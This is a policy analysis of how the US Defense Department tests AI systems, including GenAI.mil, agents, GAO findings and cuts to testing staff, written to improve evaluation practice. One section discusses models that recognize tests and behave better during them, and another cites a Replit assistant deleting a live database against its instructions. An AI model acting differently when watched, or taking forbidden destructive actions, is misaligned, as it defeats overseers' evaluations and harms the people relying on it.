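Summaries can also be accurate but omit important details. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that these won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems stay hidden. Orr is writing about public accountability, but the point applies to testers too. Testers who know that a dataset contains 120,000 frames of vehicles still don't know whether the annotators labelled trucks under netting.

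Other knowledge is never written down. FEMA officials told a vendor about weaknesses in its model, such as trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but kept no record of the feedback, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. The next agency to buy from that vendor may have to find the same weaknesses itself. The Defense Department's manual requires test teams to record the problems they find, to inform later test planning. But the department had no policy of systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, and it agreed to GAO's recommendation in April 2026 to adopt one.

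### What interpretability can add

Even perfect records of how engineers made a model don't explain why it gave a particular answer. A tester could read every line of the training code and look at all 120,000 frames without learning whether the detector recognizes trucks or their shadows. Interpretability researchers try to answer such questions by examining the model itself. The Defense Innovation Board thought that explainable AI might provide another method of verification. The manual requires operational testers to evaluate interpretability, which it defines as how far humans can interpret a model's decisions, but it sets no standard for it.

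One of the simplest methods is to cover part of an image and see how the model's score changes. Suppose a tester takes 100 desert frames and paints over each truck's shadow, and the average score falls from 0.90 to 0.35. Painting over a patch of bare ground of the same size lowers it only to 0.88. The detector evidently relies heavily on shadows, so it may fail under cloud. The tester learns this from existing footage, before anyone has flown on a cloudy day, and can schedule cloudy-day flights first.

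Interpretability can also help after a failure. If the detector misses a truck, testers can cover different parts of the image, which may show that a strip of netting lowered the score. They can also look inside the network for patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable things, such as wheels or gun barrels. These patterns may reveal cues that the testers would not have thought to cover.

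None of this gives testers a failure rate. An explanation of 100 frames may not hold for the next 100, because a network can use shadows in the desert and outlines over grass. Explanations can also be wrong. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some widely used methods for highlighting the important parts of an image produced much the same picture even after the researchers randomized the network's learned values, so such a picture can't reveal much about what the network learned.

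A convincing explanation may make an analyst too trusting. If the display highlights the part of the image that led the detector to mark a tank, the highlight will fall on the tank whether it is real or inflatable. For now, testers can best use interpretability to decide what to test next. In the shadow example, they would still have to fly under cloud to find out how many trucks the detector misses there.

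## Can a general-purpose AI model have a well-defined use?

The drone detector's makers could write down its one job before they collected any images, but a general-purpose model has no single job to write down. A large language model, the most common kind, learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and further training makes it follow instructions. One person can use it to summarize a travel regulation, and another can use it to compare two plans for moving a brigade. "Answers whatever anyone types" is an explicit use but not a well-defined one, because a tester can't use it to decide which inputs to try or what counts as a right answer.

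According to USD(R&E), the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states is feasible only if somebody can describe its performance envelope, so that testers can estimate results between and beyond the points they tried. The drone detector's 65,536 combinations of conditions were already too many to test in flight. A 20-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible forms. Most are gibberish, but nobody has a short list of conditions for sorting the sensible ones, as they do with terrain and weather for drone footage.

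### GenAI.mil and the department's agents

In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. It began with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department expects people to use its version of ChatGPT for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

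In September, a senior official said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Another official gave a higher figure of more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Either count is more than half the department's workforce. The department also plans to put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks.

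Besides asking questions, many of these people have built agents. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as searching a database or editing a file, receives the result, and picks the next action. By April 2026 staff had used GenAI.mil to build 100,000 agents. The January 2026 strategy also started Agent Network, a Department of War project to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The harm from an agent's mistake could range from an afternoon lost over a travel claim to deaths from an error in a kill chain.

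The department reported 378 AI use cases in February 2026, according to GAO, which defines a use case as a specific scenario in which someone uses AI. One entry can cover many agents, so the inventory could cover all 100,000 agents, but 378 entries are too few to describe what each agent is for.

### What the testing rules leave out

The manual for operational testers "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The Department of Defense promised to update it when test procedures for these types of AI mature. Both named exclusions affect the models on GenAI.mil, because these models generate text and their developers typically use reinforcement learning late in training.

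Excluding generative AI from the manual made sense in December 2024, because the manual's rules depend on labelled examples with known answers, and a request to draft a logistics plan has no single right answer. Generative AI can still be tested, and the department's general testing instruction still applies to the systems it covers. But testers of a language model have no binding procedures for independent datasets or drift like those for the drone detector, and the department opened GenAI.mil about a year after the manual took effect.

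Several later documents come close to filling the gap. The CDAO's December 2024 toolkit for generative AI helps teams assess their own projects. The 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems supports developmental testing of "components, applications, and systems", but the Department of Defense offers it as guidance. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes new procedures that the department's chief information officer put into effect in September 2026. These concern how people build software with AI.

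A procurement memorandum followed in October to carry out President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Truthfulness overlaps with reliability, but a model that answers history questions accurately and without bias could still order the wrong spare part.

The closest match to the reliable principle may be the CDAO's policy "sandboxes", in which officials from several agencies check particular uses against existing policy. GAO reports that they look for gaps, risks and problems with safety or performance. The sandboxes at least begin with a particular use, but they are still policy reviews and don't replace a trial with typical users.

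The models on GenAI.mil did undergo security testing. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that ChatGPT joined after months of such tests. The department has cleared all three vendors' products for Impact Level 5, its highest authorization for environments that hold sensitive unclassified data. In the principle's terms, the tests and clearance are evidence that a system is secure, but they don't measure how often it would give a supply officer the wrong quantity.

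As of early December 2026, the department seems to have published no generative AI equivalent of the manual. Outsiders also have less information than before. The department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office this autumn, and Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the redesigned website no longer gives basic details of the office's priorities and structure.

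### New models in 30 days, for "any lawful use"

Two orders in the January 2026 strategy are directly relevant to defined uses and testing. The Secretary told the CDAO to get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The Secretary also gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

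The "any lawful use" clause in these orders limits what a vendor may forbid. It doesn't oblige anyone to use a model for everything lawful, and a programme can still write down a narrower use and test the model for that. The clause is therefore a weak argument that the orders contradict the reliable principle's call for well-defined uses. One could also argue that they contradict the principle because 30 days sounds too short for testing.

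The clause would contradict the principle only if a programme treated it as the definition of the use. "Lawful" covers everything from spelling corrections to air strikes, so a tester could not sample the uses it permits. A vendor's restrictions also sometimes reflect what it knows about its model's weaknesses, and if the contract removes those restrictions, the department's own testers have to find the weaknesses.

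The department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was partly about this. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would keep its models out of lethal autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Vincent reports that the department demanded unrestricted access for what its leaders consider "lawful purposes". That demand concerns who decides how the models are used and doesn't address Amodei's point about reliability, because a model can be bad at a lawful use. Unrestricted access also wouldn't remove the need for tests, since Directive 3000.09 requires testing of autonomous weapons whatever the vendor's contract allows.

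The argument about time is stronger. Suppose an office application needs 300 trials with real users, at 20 minutes each. Three people could finish those 100 hours of testing in a week, so 30 days is plenty for one application. But if the department had 100 such applications running on the same model, each new release would require 10,000 hours of testing, or about 60 people working full time for the month. With three vendors releasing new models several times a year, the testers might never catch up.

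The department could avoid much of this by making a new model available within 30 days and moving each application to it only after that application passes its tests. Low-stakes uses would move first. This fits the wording of the target, which concerns when the department deploys a model, but fits less well with the Secretary's insistence that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old". The Secretary has stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be right for a tool that drafts memos, where delay does some harm and errors do little. The strategy applies that view across the department, without distinguishing such tools from agents that help choose targets.

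### Testing the application

A general-purpose model may have no single use, so the main answer is to define and test each application built on it. An application, which is the model together with its instructions, data, tools and users, can have a single use.

For example, a supply office might build an assistant to help clerks order spare parts. Its defined use could read:

> The assistant reads emailed requests for vehicle parts, finds each part in the current catalogue, and drafts an order. A supply clerk checks the part number and quantity before sending the order. The assistant can't send orders itself. If a part is not in the catalogue, the assistant returns the request to the clerk without a draft. Fewer than one draft in 100 has a wrong part number or quantity.

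This definition is as testable as the drone detector's. The office probably has thousands of old requests with known right answers. If testers run the model on a random sample of 473 of them and find at most one wrong draft, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate on requests like these is below 1 per cent.

A language model may also answer the same request differently on different days, so testers should run some requests several times. Because these repeats all use the same request, they provide less evidence than the same number of different requests.

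The evidence belongs to the whole combination, so a change to any part of it can make the evidence out of date.

| Part of the application | In the parts assistant | A change that calls for new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One version, at one reasoning setting | The vendor updates the model |
| Instructions | Draft orders only for parts in the catalogue | Someone rewrites them to save time |
| Data | The current parts catalogue | The catalogue adds aircraft parts |
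| Tools | Search the catalogue; write a draft | Permission to send orders |
| Users | Trained supply clerks | Drivers who order their own parts |

The manual already puts tests of the complete system first for the kinds of AI it covers, and the Department of Defense expects those tests to vary with the model's role in people's work. Extending this approach to generative AI would require new procedures but not a new philosophy of testing.

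Application testing works best where ordinary software can limit what the model does. The parts assistant can't order a part that doesn't exist if a simple program checks each part number against the catalogue. Written instructions are a much weaker limit, because testers can only estimate how often a model will follow them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the case of an AI assistant from the software company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. The assistant could not have done so if it had lacked permission to delete anything, and testers can check a permission in minutes.

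### Where application testing breaks down

An open chat box has a model, instructions and users, but the users choose the task each time they type. Testers could sample real requests from the logs, sort them into common jobs, and test the model on each job. This would cover most of the traffic but miss rare uses. Suppose GenAI.mil's 500,000 heavy users each send ten messages a day, and one message in 10,000 asks for help with a drug dose. There would be 500 such requests a day, but a random sample of 1,000 messages would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including at least one.

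The department could instead define the chat box's use narrowly, for example as "drafting and summarizing documents that a person familiar with the subject checks before anyone relies on them". This is reasonable for low-stakes work, which the Defense Innovation Board thought might need little or no assurance. But nothing in the software enforces the limit, so an officer can paste in a medical question as easily as a memo. A list of forbidden uses would have the same weakness and would also leave the permitted uses undefined.

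Each of the 100,000 agents that staff have built is an application with its own instructions and tools, so each could in principle have a defined use. But running 299 trials on every agent would take almost 30 million trials, and someone would have to know the right answers. It would be better to test a small number of templates with fixed tools and let staff change only the documents an agent reads. An agent that sorts meeting notes could then rely on the template's tests, while one that needs a new tool would need its own tests. The strategy's Enterprise Agents project would be well suited to developing these templates, since it has to write a playbook for building and deploying agents.

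A shortage of computing power may push the department in the same direction. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, told the September conference that models should be "fit for purpose" and the right size for their use, as Harper reports. He was worried about the shortage, not about reliability, but the department has to specify what a model is for before it can choose the right size.

Battle management is the hardest case because requests vary, the enemy interferes, and a plan can look sensible even if it would have failed. Testers can check parts of the job, such as whether an agent reads fuel levels correctly or proposes a route over a destroyed bridge, but passing those checks doesn't show that the whole plan is good. Testers also often can't tell whether a commercial model was trained on an exercise scenario, because vendors disclose little about their training data.

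### Small error rates over many steps

Small error rates also add up when an agent works through many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. To complete nine runs out of ten without an error, it would have to get each step right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

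If a person or a program checks each step and corrects nine out of ten errors, the error rate per step falls from 2 to 0.2 per cent, and the chance of completing all 50 steps without an error rises from 36 to about 90 per cent. But a person who has to check every step may save little time by using the agent.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best averaged 85.8 per cent on that measure.

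The results also show why multiplying error rates can mislead. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries. If every try had carried the same independent risk of error, it would have got all 16 right for only 70 per cent of the groups. The actual figure was 92.4 per cent, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. A single trial is enough to expose a question that a model always gets wrong, and a programme can exclude that kind of task from the defined use. Across all 18 models, though, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others, which a single trial can easily miss.

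The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, made a large difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's score for 16 correct answers fell from 92.4 per cent at a very high setting to 74.3 per cent at a low one. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 83.4 and 80.9 per cent at the same settings. The upgrade improved the score at the high setting but apparently lowered it at the low one, although that drop is small enough to be chance. An office that ran the older model at the low setting to save money could get a less reliable application by upgrading to a better model. This supports testing the application and rerunning the tests before each upgrade. Keeping an old model can also mean lower reliability, as Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 per cent, compared with 49.7 for Fable 5.1.

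GenAI.mil's users can choose among several vendors' models, so a programme might have one model check another. Results from Kelly and colleagues suggest that this check could miss errors the models share. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although they rarely failed on the other three. For pictures, a human checker may complement a model better, because people were most accurate on the visual questions, where the models were weakest.

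These scores probably understate how reliable the models are in everyday work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People in the study, working alone and without tools, got 91 per cent of the original questions right, so replacing a model with a person would not guarantee consistency either. The study did not cover agents or Grok.

Rabanser and colleagues did test agents. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 research tasks that needed tools such as web browsing, and on 26 customer-service tasks such as changing an airline booking. They ran each task five times under the same conditions, then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the tools fail.

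An agent's consistency can be measured separately from its success. If an agent completes a task in a share *p* of its runs, one measure of its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Giving constant failure a high score suits a defined use, because a programme can exclude a task that an agent always fails but can't easily plan around one that it fails at random.

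Over two years of releases, reliability improved only slightly, much less than accuracy. Most agents handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many were sensitive to rewording that didn't change the meaning of their instructions. A battle-management agent with this weakness might deal with a lost radio link but produce different plans for "move the reserve to the bridge" and "send the reserve to the bridge". Testers should therefore give the same order in several wordings.

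In recent models, the agents' confidence in their own work matched their average success rate more closely. On the research tasks, however, their confidence did not become a better guide to which attempts succeeded, and in some of the newest models it became a worse one. A programme can't safely let such an agent decide when to ask a person for help.

The models in this study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best, and two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for conclusions about all agents. The newest agents may well be more consistent. The study's most durable advice is that agents with more autonomy should have to be more reliable. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks can be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately.

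### When a model can recognize a test

All of these measurements assume that a model behaves in use as it did in testing, which can fail to hold if the model can tell the two apart. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented names, unusually tidy files or a conveniently timed temptation to break a rule. Models learn from text that includes many descriptions of AI tests, and their later training consists largely of graded tasks. A model can therefore learn to behave differently in situations that look like tests, without anybody intending it.

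Volkswagen installed software that recognized the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. The cars passed, then emitted far more pollution on the road. Engineers designed that deception, but a language model could learn by accident to recognize tests and behave differently during them, which would make the problem harder to find.

Test results are much weaker evidence of how an agent behaves in real use if it can recognize when it is being tested. Suppose an agent gets through 299 trials without breaking a rule, which would normally show that it breaks the rule less than 1 per cent of the time. If it recognizes nine tenths of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only about 30 trials give evidence of its behaviour in real use. Those 30 show only that it breaks the rule less than about 10 per cent of the time. If it recognizes every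 trial, the test shows nothing about real use, and running more trials of the same kind won't help.

An agent might also make the opposite error and treat a real operation as an exercise, because armed forces hold exercises constantly and the two look so similar. It could then take risks that would be harmless in a simulation.

Testers can make a test harder to recognize by using real requests, real file names and working copies of real tools. They can also run an agent alongside people on live work, recording what it would have done without letting it act. The parts assistant, for example, would draft orders for a month while clerks wrote their own, and testers would then compare the two. This method is less useful for an agent meant for a war that has not started, because there is no live work to run it on.

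## Does the Defense Department test its AI as the principle demands?

The Defense Department does not seem to publish how many of its AI systems have a written definition of their use, tests within that use and a plan to keep testing. The best public evidence is a review that a Senate committee requested in 2024 and GAO released on 14 October 2026. It suggests that practice varies widely between programmes and that the office meant to raise the standard is understaffed.

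### Ten AI uses out of 378

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI use. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. EconoTimes reports these results:

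| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after fielding | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 offices had identified some; 4 had not |
| Requirements that match the department's Responsible AI tenets | 4 said there were none |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance, or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up |

Seven out of ten is fairly encouraging for monitoring, though respondents were describing what they expected rather than what had been done. The three who did not know are more worrying, because the manual for operational testers had required a monitoring plan for about six months when the survey began. Their answers may have innocent explanations, since the manual does not apply to generative AI, some of the systems may have been years from fielding, and the person who answered may not have been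 the one who knew.

The answers about risk are also hard to interpret, because an office that has identified no operational risks may have a harmless system or may not have looked for any. The manual bases the amount of testing on the risks, so an office that has never considered them can't say how much testing its system needs.

The Responsible AI tenets are six priorities that the Deputy Secretary set in May 2021 for putting the ethical principles into practice. One is to build responsible AI into programmes' requirements, and another covers testing, real-time monitoring and user feedback. Four respondents said that none of their requirements matched the tenets. Perhaps nobody had asked for a reliable system, or perhaps the requirements included an ordinary performance target, such as finding 90 per cent of trucks, that nobody had labelled as responsible AI. The first would matter much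 more, but the published answers don't show which it was.

GAO warned that its ten selected cases can't show how common any of this is. It did not choose them at random, and taking one use from each component gives a command with five AI projects as much weight as a service with 100. Even in a random sample of ten from the 378 uses that officials had counted by February 2026, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with anything from about 7 to 65 per cent of all uses, or roughly 25 to 245 of them. Officials also told GAO that the true total was probably higher than 378.

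The reliable principle covers all the department's AI capabilities, so even a small sample could show that the department was falling short if it included one system that nobody planned to monitor. GAO's survey comes close to showing this but doesn't quite, because answering "did not know" is not the same as answering "no".

The survey also predates the January 2026 strategy and the opening of GenAI.mil, so the answers in the table describe the department before it sped up its adoption of AI. GAO did update its summaries of the ten cases through March 2026.

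According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps respondent wrote that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. Much of the department's most dangerous work, including targeting, happens on those systems, so the tools were missing where a mistake could do the most harm. An Air Force respondent wrote that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, a problem the traceable principle should prevent.

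### Three filled posts out of ten

Officials told GAO that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was supposed to speed up AI adoption by building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring". A 2023 memorandum authorized ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of them by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

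The department's 2022 plan for responsible AI contained 64 lines of effort, which assigned tools, processes and other work to particular offices. In April 2026, almost four years later, 29 of them were still unfinished. The count may overstate the department's progress, because the easier jobs probably came first. For example, one of the earliest tasks that components completed was naming or hiring someone to lead their work on responsible AI, which is much simpler than building a tool that testers can use.

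The Responsible AI Working Council, which brings these people together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had problems the council could have helped with. The Joint Staff, for example, had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what others were doing while it set up its own governance. The council has met again since, but it has no charter defining its members' roles or how often it should meet, so GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

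None of this shows directly that the department tests too little. The ten posts were never meant for testers, because the department leaves testing to its components. A well-run programme can test its system properly without central help, though a small programme is more likely to need it. If ten programmes each have to work out how to monitor a detector for drift, they will duplicate work, and some will do it badly.

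GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email, but it may be slow to act, judging by its response to an earlier recommendation that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. In August 2024 the department planned to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish the work. GAO had received no further information by September 2025. Until the department can identify its AI specialists, it will be hard to tell whether it has enough of them to test its systems.

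### The cuts at the operational testing office

DOT&E, which oversees operational testing, lost far more staff. In a 27 May 2025 memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 106 of the 126 posts had been filled, so most of the posts he cut were occupied. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

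GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff who assess individual programmes said they had taken on more programmes, or ones in unfamiliar fields. The office also lost access to test data for about two months because the memorandum ended the support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit that stores the data.

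The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of their tests. Before the cuts, the office had about two programmes for every authorized civilian post. By January 2026, it had recovered to 45 posts but still had nearly four programmes for each, even with the shorter list.

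The recovery has been uneven. According to GAO, the cyber unit fell from ten posts to five and then rose to nine, while the land warfare unit fell from 19 to four and has recovered only to five. That is better for testing the security of AI systems than for testing the effectiveness of those that soldiers use. Scanlon reports that the office also abolished a directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies. That loss will probably make it harder for the office to write the promised generative AI update to its manual for operational testers of AI.

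DOT&E mostly oversees tests that the services' own agencies run, so a smaller office need not mean fewer tests. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. It also reported a higher risk of undocumented faults in new weapons, but no confirmed case of one. The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because the office that would document such faults now has far fewer people to find them. GAO did not separate AI programmes from the rest, so the effect on AI testing is inferred from the effect on testing in general.

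It has also become harder for outsiders to check the department's testing. DOT&E's annual reports, which the office has removed from its website, used to describe how individual weapons performed in tests. POGO, a watchdog group, has archived the old ones. In an August 2026 letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the two Armed Services committees asked the department to restore them. They argued that the law requires an unclassified version of each report and complained that the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts.

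### The case for moving faster

The department's leaders defend these changes by arguing that slow delivery itself endangers troops. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a programme wastes money or produces something disappointing, and operational risk is the chance that forces fail in the field. The January 2026 strategy applies the same reasoning to AI when it lists testing among its blockers and accepts "imperfect alignment" as the smaller risk.

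The strategy's Barrier Removal Board gives that judgement some force because it can waive non-statutory requirements. It can't waive the initial operational tests that the law requires for major programmes, but the rules specific to AI, such as those requiring an independent test dataset, a monitoring plan and a model card, come from the department's own manual. The board could apparently waive them all. A major programme would still undergo an operational test, but that test might not suit a machine-learning system.

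The department has good reason to field AI quickly, because a model delayed by even two years would be obsolete. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that the department expected its major weapon programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable capability, up from about ten years in 2019.

Field experiments can also be better tests than formal ones. Suppose a brigade takes the drone detector on a two-week exercise. The analysts are tired, the radio link fails, and the opposing unit hides its trucks in ways no test planner thought of. Those two weeks might reveal more about the detector than months of testing on a range. The strategy encourages such experiments, and one of its projects, Swarm Forge, has combat units and technology companies try new ways of fighting with AI together. The strategy also calls for metrics of how new AI affects the mission, which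 is close to what operational testers mean by effectiveness.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a tool that warns of incoming drones would save four lives a month, and a full test would take six months. During the test, 24 people would die whom the tool would have saved. Suppose also that the tool has a 20 per cent chance of having a hidden fault, which would lead to 100 deaths before anyone discovered it. Fielding the tool at once would then lead to 20 expected deaths, slightly fewer than waiting, even if the full test would catch every fault.

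The best reply uses the same example. If a one-month test would catch three quarters of such faults, the delay would lead to four deaths and the remaining faults to an expected five, for a total of nine, ignoring the time needed to fix a fault. The short test is much better than either a full test or none, so an argument against slow testing doesn't justify skipping tests. The result also depends heavily on the 20 per cent chance of a fault. If the chance were 50 per cent, fielding at once would lead to 50 deaths on average, more than twice as many as waiting for the full test. A programme can't estimate that chance very well without some testing.

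An experiment is also only useful as a test if somebody records the right things. If the analysts on the exercise report 50 trucks, nobody can judge the detector without knowing how many trucks it missed. The organizers can easily find out by putting a satellite tracker on each truck and comparing its route with the detector's marks. But somebody has to plan this in advance, note which version of the model was running, and decide what result would count as failure. Otherwise the brigade will have only a general impression of the detector, which is likely to be favourable if the organizers also wanted to buy the system.

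Exercises are also usually small. If the detector found all 30 trucks in an exercise, and each truck were an independent trial, the result would show only that it misses fewer than about one in ten. That assurance may be enough for a tool that directs an analyst's attention, but it is far from enough for a weapon.

Hegseth's distinction between the two kinds of risk is weakest on operational tests. A programme that skips a budget review takes more acquisition risk, but skipping a test with real users in realistic conditions leaves faults for troops to find in combat. That raises operational risk, which Hegseth wants to lower. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) suggests that some officers share this concern.

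### Testing earlier and more often

GAO's December 2025 review of weapons testing describes a way to reduce the conflict between speed and rigour. GAO found that leading companies deliver complicated products quickly by testing them throughout development. They bring testers in early, test in repeated rounds with user feedback in each, and use digital twins, virtual copies of a product that can stand in for it in some tests.

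More testing can save time. Suppose the drone detector fails in low sun. If testers first discover this in month ten of a 12-month programme, the developer has to collect new footage, retrain the model and repeat the flights, and the detector might arrive four months late. If testers instead fly a small trial every month from the start, they could find the problem in month three, while the developer is still collecting footage. The detector would then arrive on time, even with far more tests.

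The department's policies mostly don't require this. GAO found some of these practices in the rules for software and for urgent needs, but they were largely missing from the rules for major programmes and the faster "middle tier", which account for most of the money. Officials from nearly half the programmes GAO examined did not consult testers when writing their acquisition strategies. Leaving testers out can cause delays and raise costs. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. In such cases, involving testers earlier would have saved more time than cutting the tests.

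GAO also rejected the common complaint that testing causes delays, and the department's testers agree with it on this point. GAO compared testing to a "canary in the coal mine", because tests reveal problems that began with unrealistic plans. The department and the Navy objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays, and GAO clarified its wording.

The review covered weapons in general, so applying its advice to an AI model takes some care. Repeated rounds of testing need a steady supply of fresh test data. They also need more of the testers' time, which is a problem for a department that has just cut its main testing office.

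GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Navy rejected the recommendation that test plans include formal agreements with users on how to gather their feedback, because programmes already have to work with fleet operators under its policy. GAO replied that planning a test with users is not the same as getting their feedback throughout it. By 12 August 2026 the department had not addressed any of the 13, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

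Some of the department's plans support more thorough testing, while others reduce oversight of it. A draft of its policy on developmental testing would call for a "campaign of learning covering the entire capability life cycle", which is very close to the reliable principle's demand for testing across "entire life-cycles". But when Hegseth reorganized weapons buying in November 2025, the instructions were to reduce test oversight as well as to modernize test infrastructure and make testing more adaptable. These changes may make it easier for programmes to test well, but fewer people will be checking on programmes whose managers would rather not test.

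### What Congress has required

Congress has so far legislated more on who oversees testing than on how to test AI. Section 904 of the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for DOT&E to do its job. The lawmakers who signed the August letter say the department is not meeting this requirement. The 2026 spending law also came with an instruction to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected DOT&E's testing work. Scanlon notes that the office had not sent that report by May.

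The 2026 act has one broad provision on assessing AI, which required the department to set up a team by June 2026 to oversee the assessment of AI models, to produce a common framework for assessing them by June 2027, and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Because these duties are statutory, the Barrier Removal Board can't waive them. But the timetable is slow for a department that wants new models within 30 days of release, and a framework for assessing models could easily miss faults in the applications that people build on them.

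The 2027 bill was still unfinished in early December 2026. The Senate committee's version would require DOT&E to make sure autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. This would be a demanding duty for an office with 45 civilian posts, and it would have little effect without the money that section 904 is supposed to guarantee.

GAO has also suggested that lawmakers consider whether to require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier programmes, most of which are not now on its list. Its staff worry that the services could use that route to avoid operational tests. Such oversight may matter more for AI than any new test method, since a department in a hurry will probably buy much of its AI by the fastest routes. But Congress would have to pay for more staff, or the office would have even less time for each programme on its longer list.
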